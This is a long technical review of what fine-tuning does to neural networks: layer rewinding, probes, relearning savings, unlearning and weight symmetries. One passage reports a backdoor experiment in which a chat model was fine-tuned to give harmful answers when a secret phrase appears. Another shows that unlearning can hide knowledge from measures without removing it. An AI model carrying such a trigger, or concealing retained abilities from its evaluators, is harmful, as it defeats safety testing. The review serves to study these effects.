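Neyshabur and colleagues applied both tests to the ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. They scaled the noise to the size of each layer's weights, so that layers wouldn't seem fragile just because their weights were small. Because the network later overfitted, they began from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. They followed the actual path of training as well as the straight line.

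Layers closer to the output were generally more critical. Neyshabur and colleagues see this as support for the view that layers near the input hold general features, which fine-tuning can reuse, while later layers specialise in the new task. But the first layer was critical too, which doesn't fit this account so well.

The pattern was similar to that of networks trained from random weights, except that the output layer became critical after fine-tuning. Neyshabur and colleagues expected this. The new output layer started from random weights, so rewinding it removes everything it learned, and the result is not evidence that fine-tuning replaced pretrained content. Training from scratch may give the lower layers more opportunity to adapt to a random output layer, whereas fine-tuning starts with features that suited a different output layer.

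### When a failed rewind is only a mismatch

If accuracy drops sharply after a rewind, the layer may have learned something necessary for the task, or it may just no longer fit with the other layers. Suppose that further training only reordered the units in the digit network's last hidden layer and rearranged the output weights to match. Rewinding either layer alone would ruin the network's accuracy, but rewinding both would restore the original network. The two failed rewinds would suggest that both layers had learned something essential, even though the training had left the network's answers unchanged.

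Zhang and colleagues' ResNets show a less extreme version of this. When they reset all the blocks in the table to their starting weights at once after normal training, the deeper networks performed badly on CIFAR-10. But when they froze those blocks at their random starting weights throughout training, ResNet-152 had an error of only 9.17%. The network could learn the task without training those blocks, but when they were trained, the other layers came to depend on their changes.

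One way to detect a mismatch between rewound and fine-tuned layers is to compare the network's score after rewinding one layer with its score before fine-tuning, when every layer had its starting weights. If rewinding one layer gives a lower score than rewinding all of them, the mismatch must be causing some of the damage.

### When a harmless rewind hides a useful update

Testing layers one at a time can also make their updates look less important than they are. In a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers, Zhang and colleagues could rewind any single layer after the first without much harm, but the network failed when they rewound all of those layers together. It did much better when they rewound alternate layers. They could often rewind about half of a network's layers at once if they chose them well.

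Several parts of a network can learn to do the same job. To test this, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP's image network to recognise 13 patterns in artificial financial charts, which raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. They then reset each group of updated weights to its starting values and, in a separate test, kept that group's updates and reset all the others.

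Setting the attention matrices $W_v$ and $W_o$ in these blocks back to their starting weights left accuracy at 98.5%. When Liao and colleagues instead kept only the updates to these matrices, accuracy reached 82.2%, a gain of 81% of the full improvement. Keeping only the updates to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention, recovered 99% of the improvement. Either group of updates could produce most of the improvement alone, so removing the attention updates had no visible effect while the feed-forward updates remained.

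The updates to $W_v$ and $W_o$ recovered 75% of the improvement in loss, while a random selection of the same number of updates from each block recovered 56%. Liao and colleagues matched the number of weights but not the size of the updates, which may explain part of the gap.

Some of the damage also didn't show up in accuracy. After the apparently harmless rewind, the correct answer's score led the next best by an average of 6.1, down from 7.6. On a harder task, recognising types of aircraft, rewinding the same matrices lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points.

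### Rewinding and swapping layers in language models

Several studies have reset layers in fine-tuned language models to their starting weights, and their results differ on which layers matter. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restored parameters in four layers at a time in a 32-layer model, after fine-tuning on five datasets. The middle column of the table gives the range over six groups of layers.

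| Fine-tuning dataset | Score with layers 0–3 restored | Layers 4–27 | Layers 28–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 55.1–57.1 | 57.6 |
| 1 | 21.6 | 57.8–58.2 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 56.5–59.5 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 59.1–59.4 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 53.1–54.0 | 47.3 |

The study concludes that the lowest layers are the most important for preserving the model's behaviour. The results could also be explained by a mismatch between the restored first four layers and the later layers, which depend on their output. If the model scored well above 2.8 before fine-tuning, a mismatch would more likely explain the collapse on dataset 3. The effect of restoring layers also depends on the data, since restoring the last four did no obvious harm on two datasets but considerable harm on a third.

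*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* found more agreement between datasets. The researchers fine-tuned five chat or instruct models on five datasets each, rewound groups of neighbouring layers and measured the loss. Each model's ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.87. The study uses "most modified by fine-tuning" for the layers whose rewinding increased the loss most, not those whose weights moved furthest.

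These layers, where the representation shifts most, might be sensitive to any disturbance. Measuring the damage from a random change of the same size would help test this. A second experiment gives some independent evidence that these layers matter for learning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. Freezing the five layers with the largest shifts in representation reduced the success rate to 9%, while freezing the five with the smallest shifts reduced it to 17.7%.

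In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) swapped blocks of layers between base models and their fine-tuned versions, in both directions. With the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points. Swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.2 points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in other models and tasks, and suggest that late layers depend more closely on their neighbours.

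Differences this small could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence about which layers matter. The swaps did little harm, which is more informative. Layers from the two versions could still use each other's activations, even at the end of the network, where a separate fine-tuning run had changed the weights most. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge that both versions probably have from pretraining. To find where the model stores what it learned in fine-tuning, researchers would need a task that the fine-tuned version does much better than the base model.

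## Probing and relearning a forgotten task

Researchers have two main ways to test what a network retains of a task it can no longer do. They train a small classifier to recover the old answers from the network's internal activations, or they retrain the whole network on the old task and count how many training steps the earlier learning saves. Both tests involve new training, so researchers have to distinguish what the network retained from anything learned during the test.

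### Linear probes

To make a linear probe, an experimenter freezes the network, records one layer's activations $h(x)$ for a set of labelled inputs, and trains a linear classifier on them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\,\big(w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c\big)$$

This training changes only the probe's own numbers, $w_c$ and $b_c$. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so high accuracy means the layer already separates the classes in a simple way. The new output layer that Trivedi and Melwani fitted to a frozen network was a linear probe.

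Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, use probes to define two levels of forgetting. Let $A_{jj}$ be the network's accuracy on task $j$ just after learning it, and $A_{ij}$ its accuracy on task $j$ after later training on task $i$. Shallow forgetting is the change in the network's own accuracy, $A_{ij}-A_{jj}$. Deep forgetting is the change in the accuracy of a probe trained from scratch each time, $A^*_{ij}-A^*_{jj}$. If the network's accuracy falls from 90% to 20% while the probe's falls from 92% to 85%, most of the forgetting is shallow.

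In their experiments on three image datasets, networks that started from pretrained weights had almost no deep forgetting, even when they trained on very few old images alongside the new ones. Their theory suggests that weight decay could erase the remaining information, because late in training it shrinks what is left of the old classes by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, the same factor by which it shrinks the starting weights. But weight decay can also protect old features by limiting the growth of the new classes' activations, which would otherwise drown out the old ones.

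A probe can also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
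|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling, so its success reveals less about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random labels is an unnatural task, since a simple lookup table would do it best. The comparison with random labels still shows how much a probe can memorise, but testing whether the network learned the information from the old task requires also probing an untrained network and one that never learned that task.

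A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network has lost the information, because it shows only that a linear classifier can't find that information at the probed layer (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

### Information that the network does not use

A probe may find information that the network doesn't use in its answers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models encode properties of sentences even when their task doesn't require them. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a transformer processed nested brackets, and probes could read from it the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions that the probes used for depth and distance barely affected the transformer's performance, but blocking its attention to the bracket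 that had to close next ruined it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model with 9 billion weights. The researchers split a probe that distinguishes true from false statements into features and removed different groups of them. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

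This objection applies differently when the network has forgotten the task. We would not expect a network that now classifies clothing to use its digit features, but those features could still help it relearn the old task. However, the probe may rely on other features, which the network never used for digits. An experimenter could check this before fine-tuning by removing the features that the probe uses and seeing whether accuracy on the old task falls.

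### Relearning savings

The other test trains the whole network on the old task again. If it needs $N_{\text{again}}$ steps to reach a chosen accuracy, and a control network that never learned the task needs $N_{\text{control}}$, then

$$\text{relearning saving} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{again}}}{N_{\text{control}}}$$

A network that relearns the task in 700 steps when the control needs 1,000 has a saving of 30%. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this measure in 1885 to detect memories that people could no longer recall, and researchers had applied it to neural networks by 1989.

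Relearning can reveal knowledge that a linear probe misses, because every layer can adapt. But a network may relearn a task quickly just because it has good general features. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten tasks in sequence and kept returning to the earlier ones. It needed less retraining each time it returned to a task, but from the third task onwards it also learned new tasks more and more easily. It would therefore have needed less training than an untrained network even on a task it had never seen. A good control is a network with a similar training history that lacks only the task in question.

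### A forgotten language in speech recognisers

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used such a control to study how speech recognisers forget a language. They wanted to simulate children who lose their first language after adoption into another country. As adults, these adoptees can't understand the language but relearn its sound contrasts unusually quickly. Scientists often attribute this to a biologically timed period of early learning. An artificial network doesn't mature, so if it shows the same effect, learning alone can produce it.

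Each recogniser had 109 million weights, split between a 12-layer encoder that processes the sound and a 6-layer decoder that turns the result into text. The researchers used about 1,000 hours each of French, German and English speech. In the main example, they trained a network on German for 8,400 updates, after which it got about 14% of words wrong. They then trained it only on French, starting from all its existing weights and changing only the recordings and the set of word pieces it could write.

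To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the original German decoder and measured how often the pair correctly predicted the next piece of a word. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% the decoder scored when it received shuffled input instead of a real recording, so the decoder was now predicting from the preceding text alone. Meanwhile, the network learned French quickly and eventually reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French.

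The fall to chance doesn't show that the encoder had lost all its information about German, because the old decoder may no longer have worked with the changed encoder.

The researchers did find traces of German when they trained a linear probe on each encoder layer to identify phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. Probes identified German phonemes better in the German-then-French network than in the French-only one in layers 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, but not in layers 9 to 12. A network that had learned English before French also did better than the French-only network in layers 1 to 4, presumably because English and German share many sound features. But across six pairs of languages, networks that had first learned the test language did better in the first eight layers than networks that had first learned a different one.

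The researchers also used RSA to compare how the networks arranged 500 German recordings. In layers 1 to 4, the German-then-French network stayed more similar to a German-only network than a French-only one was. This extra similarity, or trace, stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates on French and averaged 8.3%. The English-then-French network had a trace of 6.3%, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the researchers couldn't tell from RSA how much of the trace came from learning German specifically.

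The relearning test gave a clearer result. The researchers trained all three kinds of network on German until they reached 70% accuracy. The German-then-French networks needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only networks (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the English-then-French networks (10.9% to 14.8%).

The third language matters because a comparison with French-only networks can't rule out that the saving might have come from learning any two languages, or from features that suit Germanic languages in general. The English-then-French networks had both advantages, but the two results imply that they saved only about 2% compared with the French-only networks. Nearly all of the saving therefore depended on having learned German. Since English left a trace almost as large as German's in the RSA measurements but saved very little, this also suggests that the trace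 was mostly not what made relearning faster.

The researchers exchanged groups of encoder layers between German-then-French and French-only networks to locate the source of the saving. They trained each combined network on French for 2,000 steps to reduce mismatches between the layers, updating only the first and last fully connected parts of the transplanted layers. They then compared how quickly the combined networks learned German. Exchanging layers 1 to 4 reduced the saving most. The results support the conclusion that these layers accounted for much of the saving, which is more cautious than the abstract's claim that it disappeared.

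Plantinga and colleagues also left out learning-rate decay, the usual lowering of the learning rate during training. With decay, late updates may be too small to remove early traces, so traces of German could have survived just because the weights had nearly stopped changing. Without it, the weights could still change substantially throughout training on French, which makes the evidence that the traces persist more convincing. Leaving out decay did reduce accuracy somewhat. Adding one pass through the data with a falling rate lowered the German word error rate from 6.17% to 5.34%.

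The effect is reliable but modest, since the networks still needed about 86% as many steps as a French-only network. The experiment covered one architecture and three related languages, and the first stage of training was short. The trace was generally largest after 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and slightly smaller after 8,400, so longer pretraining may not leave a larger trace.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

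Other experiments have found much larger savings. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning usually leaves old abilities in place and adds a small transformation on top, which it calls a wrapper. If the pretrained network computes $f(x)$, the fine-tuned one computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper.

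They tested this with small transformers that learned to count letters in artificial strings. A network first learned several tasks, including counting the letter a, and then trained only on counting the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one. The wrapper is then $g(n)=n+1$. After fine-tuning, a network that had hardly practised counting b's in pretraining did well only on strings with this pattern, which suggests that it had learned the shortcut.

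These networks still had the old ability. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the network better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. Linear probes could also recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers, and their accuracy varied across layers much as it did before fine-tuning. The main exception was a network that had little training in counting b's before it was fine-tuned at the higher of the two learning rates.

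Jain and colleagues then taught the networks to count a's again. Networks that had practised counting b's often enough in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had hardly practised it took about 3,000. The control network, which had learned to count b's but not a's, needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy and reached it only at the higher learning rate. Compared with the control, the first group therefore needed at least 78% fewer steps and the second about 33% fewer.

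The learning rate matters for the wrapper account. The two fine-tuning rates were a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues used transformers whose weights they had set directly to run a known counting program. These networks still attended to the a's after fine-tuning at the lower rate, but at the higher rate their attention changed if the data offered no shortcut. Fine-tuning can evidently replace an old computation when the steps are large enough and the old computation helps little.

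Jain and colleagues also trained language models to write short children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. The table shows how many stories contained a twist as the models learned to write twists again. It includes only the fine-tuning method that reduced twists to the level of a control model trained on stories without them.

| Model | Before relearning | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
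|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models were ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control eventually caught up. Nearly all the study's percentages for these stories are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. The gaps at 30 steps could therefore be due to chance. Loss is better evidence, because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

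In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched full fine-tuning of larger language models in three kinds of training by setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero and changing nothing else. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed near its original level, while other methods lost up to 5.4 points. This shows that the pretrained models already had most of what the new tasks required. Ordinary fine-tuning can change many more weights, so it may not find a solution that changes so few.

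### Lost access and slow erosion

In language models, much of what looks like forgetting can be lost access to knowledge that remains. Zheng and colleagues tested whether knowledge survived the sharp fall in accuracy they observed within the first 150 steps of training on a new task. The old task was to answer questions about made-up people. They retrained the model on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. Retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it couldn't teach the model the birthdays of people who appeared only in the test. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model after 150 steps of the new task, and to 96% when they retrained it at the end of that task.

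Palit and colleagues explain how a model can lose access to many facts at once. They trained a transformer on two groups of made-up biographies, A and B, with each group's answers drawn from a different half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined.

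The model represents similar questions in similar ways, so the representations of old and new facts share a component. Early in fine-tuning, nearly every correction pushes the model towards B's half of the answers. Because of the shared component, these corrections also move the representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The model then prefers answers from the wrong half for facts from group A, although the differences between their representations remain.

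To test this explanation, the researchers split the change in the scores for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change for old facts of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is the part specific to one fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse was therefore a loss of access shared across these facts, and the slow decline came from the erosion of individual facts.

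The recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the size of each representation fixed. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the differences between the representations of individual facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to distinguish, and further training reverses it.

Palit and colleagues found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Many old facts came back without any retraining on them when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but the old facts kept declining when the new ones were about the makers of real products. Subtracting the strongest singular direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. The old facts may not have recovered in the product case because the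 kind of product helps predict its maker, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. This explanation is less certain than the evidence for lost access, because the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

The probability a model gives to a statement can also show that it retains a fact it no longer uses. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) taught a model a series of facts through repeated statements. Facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any question had kept about 69% of their original increase in log-probability. Most of the wrong answers O'Neill examined gave the newest fact instead.

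Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested whether such remnants make single facts easier to relearn. A language model with 1.5 billion weights learned invented facts, for example that the element of "Myrorak" is "zoridium". Control models saw both names the same number of times, but never together. Other models learned a wrong element for Myrorak, which gave them practice with the same question. All the models then trained on a stream of other facts, and finally on the correct fact about Myrorak.

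Models that had once learned the correct fact relearned it faster than the controls. Those that had learned a wrong answer had no detectable advantage, so practice with the question probably doesn't explain the faster relearning. The advantage was small, about 0.7 of the roughly four steps needed to teach a new fact, or 18%. The models had also only partly forgotten the fact. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what they still knew, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison between models that start at the same level. Zhou found a way to make the models almost equal, but it damaged them too badly for a meaningful comparison.

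### Trained-out behaviour

Developers often fine-tune models to stop them from using certain knowledge or behaving in certain ways. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still retain much of it. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it.

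The researchers also trained a network from random weights to imitate the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two imitators had the same training objective and behaved in nearly the same way, but one started from bilingual weights and the other from random ones. This comparison is unusually direct evidence that starting weights can preserve an ability that no longer appears in a model's outputs. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

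Measurements inside a model can give some indication of what knowledge remains after unlearning. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 language models that had supposedly unlearned facts about fictional authors. In 85% of them, the facts were more accessible internally than in a model that had never learned them. Models in which the facts were more accessible recovered them faster in later training, but the measure couldn't predict which facts would return. When the researchers trained models to score lower on this measure, the scores fell, but more knowledge came back later. The training had hidden the knowledge from the measure, so such a measure may stop being useful once it becomes a training target.

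Training can sometimes remove knowledge rather than hide it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that after a single request to remove some data, brief further training usually brought performance close to its original level. After many requests or at high learning rates, some models didn't recover, but they had usually lost other abilities too. Unlearning rarely removed only the intended knowledge permanently. Some of the recovery may have been new learning, because the main tests retrained the models on the same data that unlearning was meant to remove.

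Not seeing a behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the underlying ability. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning for an apparently unrelated purpose can accidentally undo safety training, so a model that passed its safety tests needs testing again after any further fine-tuning. To support a claim that training has removed an ability, developers would need to show that the model relearns it no faster than a comparable model that never had it.

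## Why similar weights do not show retained function

A small distance between a network's initial and fine-tuned weights is weak evidence that it has kept its old abilities, because networks with nearly identical weights can compute different functions. A large distance is also weak evidence that it has lost them, since very different weights can compute the same function. The comparison is appealing because, unlike probes and relearning tests, it needs no data from the old task and no further training.

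### Different weights with the same function

Take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output. Its input weights are 1 and −2 and its output weights are 3 and 1, so it computes

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)$$

The output is 3 for an input of 1, and 2 for an input of −1. Swapping the two units only reverses the order of the terms in the sum, so the function stays the same. But the list of weights changes from (1, −2, 3, 1) to (−2, 1, 1, 3). The dot product of the two lists is 2 and each has a squared length of 15, so their cosine similarity is 2/15, or about 0.13.

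The same is true of a layer of any size. Suppose a layer computes $\sigma(Wz+b)$ from its input $z$, and the next layer multiplies the result by $W_{\text{next}}$. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units, and the next layer's weights follow them, then

$$W_{\text{next}}P^{\top}\sigma(PWz+Pb) = W_{\text{next}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wz+b) = W_{\text{next}}\,\sigma(Wz+b)$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, and the second because $P^{\top}P$ returns every unit to its original position. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that a ResNet-50 has about $10^{55{,}109}$ equivalent arrangements of this kind, compared with at most about $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe.

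Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes a network's weights without changing its function. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so multiplying a unit's input weights by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ leaves the network's output the same. With $c = 10$ for the first unit, the example network's weights become (10, −2, 0.3, 1). They are 9.4 away from the original weights, which have a length of 3.9. Since $c$ can be as large as we like, there is no limit to how far apart the weights of two networks with the same function can be.

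Many recent language models use gated layers, in which the output of one matrix multiplies the output of another. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that these layers allow an exact rescaling too:

$$\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}S\big)\,S^{-1}W_{\text{down}} = \big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

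Here $S$ multiplies each hidden channel by a nonzero number of its own, and $S^{-1}$ divides by it again.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle a network's units, because each unit starts in its pretrained role and its weights change in small steps. But it can rescale them gradually. As in the earlier two-weight network, weight decay reduces the imbalance between a unit's input and output weights. It could therefore move the rescaled unit's weights from (10, 0.3) towards (1.73, 1.73) while gradient updates keep their product at 3. If the weights got there, they would have moved a distance of 8.4, but the unit would still compute the same function.

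### Matching separately trained networks

If separately trained networks differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering the units of one network should remove the loss barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by searching for the order that brings one network's weights closest to the other's. Their fastest method finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until the order stops changing. It takes seconds and uses no data.

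Matching removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits and between very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it lowered the barrier by 67%. ResNets of ordinary width kept a barrier, and *Mode Combinability* (2023) notes that the successful networks were 16 or 32 times wider than usual. A remaining barrier doesn't prove that the networks differ, because nobody can try every permutation. But for one task, Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no permutation can connect, so success must depend partly on how the networks were trained.

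Permutations alone are not enough to align two transformers. Rotating the activations that pass from layer to layer also leaves a network's function unchanged, if the surrounding weights rotate to compensate. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed these rotations as well as permutations, and adjusted the alignment to minimise the loss of the network formed by mixing the two models' weights.

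| Separately trained networks | Barrier without matching | Permutations only | With rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Li and Shen used more of these symmetries and adjusted both networks instead of one. The barrier between two Pythia language models with a billion weights fell from 4.60 to 0.23. It stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo models with 7 billion. Li and Shen don't know why.

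Given these results, a cosine near zero between the weights of two separately trained networks is poor evidence that they work differently. They may still work differently, though, since networks with different features can have a low loss barrier between them. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* reports that even untrained fully connected networks can share a low-loss valley once their units are suitably reordered. For convolutional networks, the study found evidence against a single shared valley, especially at high learning rates.

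### Close weights with different functions

For a small weight update $\Delta W$, the change in a network's output is approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \nabla_W f(x)\cdot\Delta W = \|\nabla_W f(x)\|\,\|\Delta W\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the update and the gradient of the output. Measuring the distance between weights gives only $\|\Delta W\|$. The effect also depends on the angle, and on the gradient, which is different for every input.

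In the two-unit network, the gradient of the output for an input of 1 is (3, 0, 1, 0). The table shows the exact effect of four updates, each of length 0.1, or 2.6% of the length of the weights.

| Update to the weights (1, −2, 3, 1) | Change in $f(1)$ | Change in $f(-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.095, 0, 0.032, 0), along the gradient | +0.32 | 0 |
| (−0.095, 0, −0.032, 0), against the gradient | −0.31 | 0 |
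| (0, 0.1, 0, 0), second unit only | 0 | −0.10 |
| (0.032, 0, −0.095, 0), at right angles to the gradient | −0.003 | 0 |

The cosine between the old and new weights is above 0.999 in every case. The last update has almost no effect because it starts to rescale the first unit, raising its input weight and lowering its output weight.

The same approximation applies to forgetting. If a network takes one gradient step on a new task with learning rate $\eta$, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) gives the change in its loss on material it had already mastered as

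$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The loss on the old task rises if its gradient and the new task's gradient oppose each other, and falls if they agree. One step can therefore worsen performance on some old examples and improve it on others. The examples most at risk are those whose gradients most oppose the new task's.

How much a model forgets also depends on which weights change. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) fine-tuned language models while freezing part of the output embeddings, the table that turns a model's last activations into scores for each word. Freezing the entries with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the model usually prevented 0.4% to 12%, but 28.5% in one small model. Altaf's comparisons of released models leave out the embeddings,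 so they would miss this source of forgetting.

Even a small part of an update can be essential. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) rebuilt trained networks from only the strongest directions of the update to each matrix. With 50 directions, the rebuilt updates kept about 88% of the original energy, but accuracy was no better than chance and began to recover only with 80 to 100 directions.

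### An unchanged effective rank

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families by the entropy effective rank of each whole weight matrix $W$, not of its update. The values were almost identical. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They inferred that later training largely preserves the directions in the weights, and therefore the knowledge from pretraining. They took this as support for the view that such training is superficial, meaning it mostly teaches a model which of its existing abilities and styles to use.

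The inference has a gap, because effective rank depends only on a matrix's singular values and not on its directions. If $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and $R$ is any rotation, then

$$RW = (RU)\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

has the same singular values and so exactly the same effective rank. If the next layer doesn't rotate to match, it receives scrambled activations, and the network will usually fail. Qi and colleagues found in 29 comparisons of released models that later training hardly changed the singular values, even when it produced models with different functions.

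Altaf tested whether similar weights show retained function, using Qwen3-0.6B. The update from the base model to the instruct model is 12.7% of the size of the weights. Altaf replaced it with random updates that matched its size in each weight matrix, then tested the models on all 1,319 school math problems in GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy | Change in effective rank of $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | |
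| Base + random update, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base + random update, second draw | 4.8% | not reported |
| Base + random directions with the real update's singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct model (base + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct model + random update | 11.9% | not reported |

The update in the fourth row has the same singular values as the real one, so it has the same size and rank by every measure. Only its directions differ, but it still ruined the model. All the altered base models had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original.

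Some of the damaged models kept generating text until they reached the length limit, but this explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Of the answers that the randomly altered base models finished, 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the intact base model.

Random changes probably do so much harm because every layer adds its own error. As a rough estimate, if a layer's inputs have no special relation to its weights, a random update 12.7% as large as the weights changes the layer's output by about 12.7%. The fine-tuning update is just as large, so it must change the weights in directions that avoid most of this damage.

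Altaf's test shows that an unchanged effective rank doesn't imply retained knowledge, since the rank barely moves even when the model can no longer do the task. The test leaves open whether post-training is superficial, and Altaf doesn't claim that it is deep. In all seven pairs of models, a random update changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real update did, so the real update has some structure that random ones lack. The damage test covers only one model and one task. We also can't use it to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning does this much harm, because training doesn't produce random updates.

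Comparing 59.5% with 64.5% also requires care because the base model saw eight worked examples before each problem, while the instruct model received the problem in its usual chat format. When Altaf added the real update to the base model and kept the worked examples, accuracy was 19.9%. Many answers reached the length limit, and this hybrid still had the base model's embeddings, so the low score isn't clear evidence of lost ability.

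The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of random and real updates. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.1 to 33.1 after a random update and to 50.1 after the real one. The instruct model had become worse at predicting plain text but slightly better at mathematics problems, so whether it kept its function depends on which task we test.

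Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit that keeps the strongest directions of the update, up to its effective rank, and weakens the rest. They reported that it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on difficult science questions from 23.7% to 28.8%. In Altaf's tests, the edit affected about 1% of the update's energy and made no measurable difference on science or mathematics. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.3% to 65.8%. A stronger reduction seemed to lower accuracy on the science questions by 3.1 points, although this could be chance. Moving a model back towards its starting weights may therefore improve accuracy on one task and reduce it on another.

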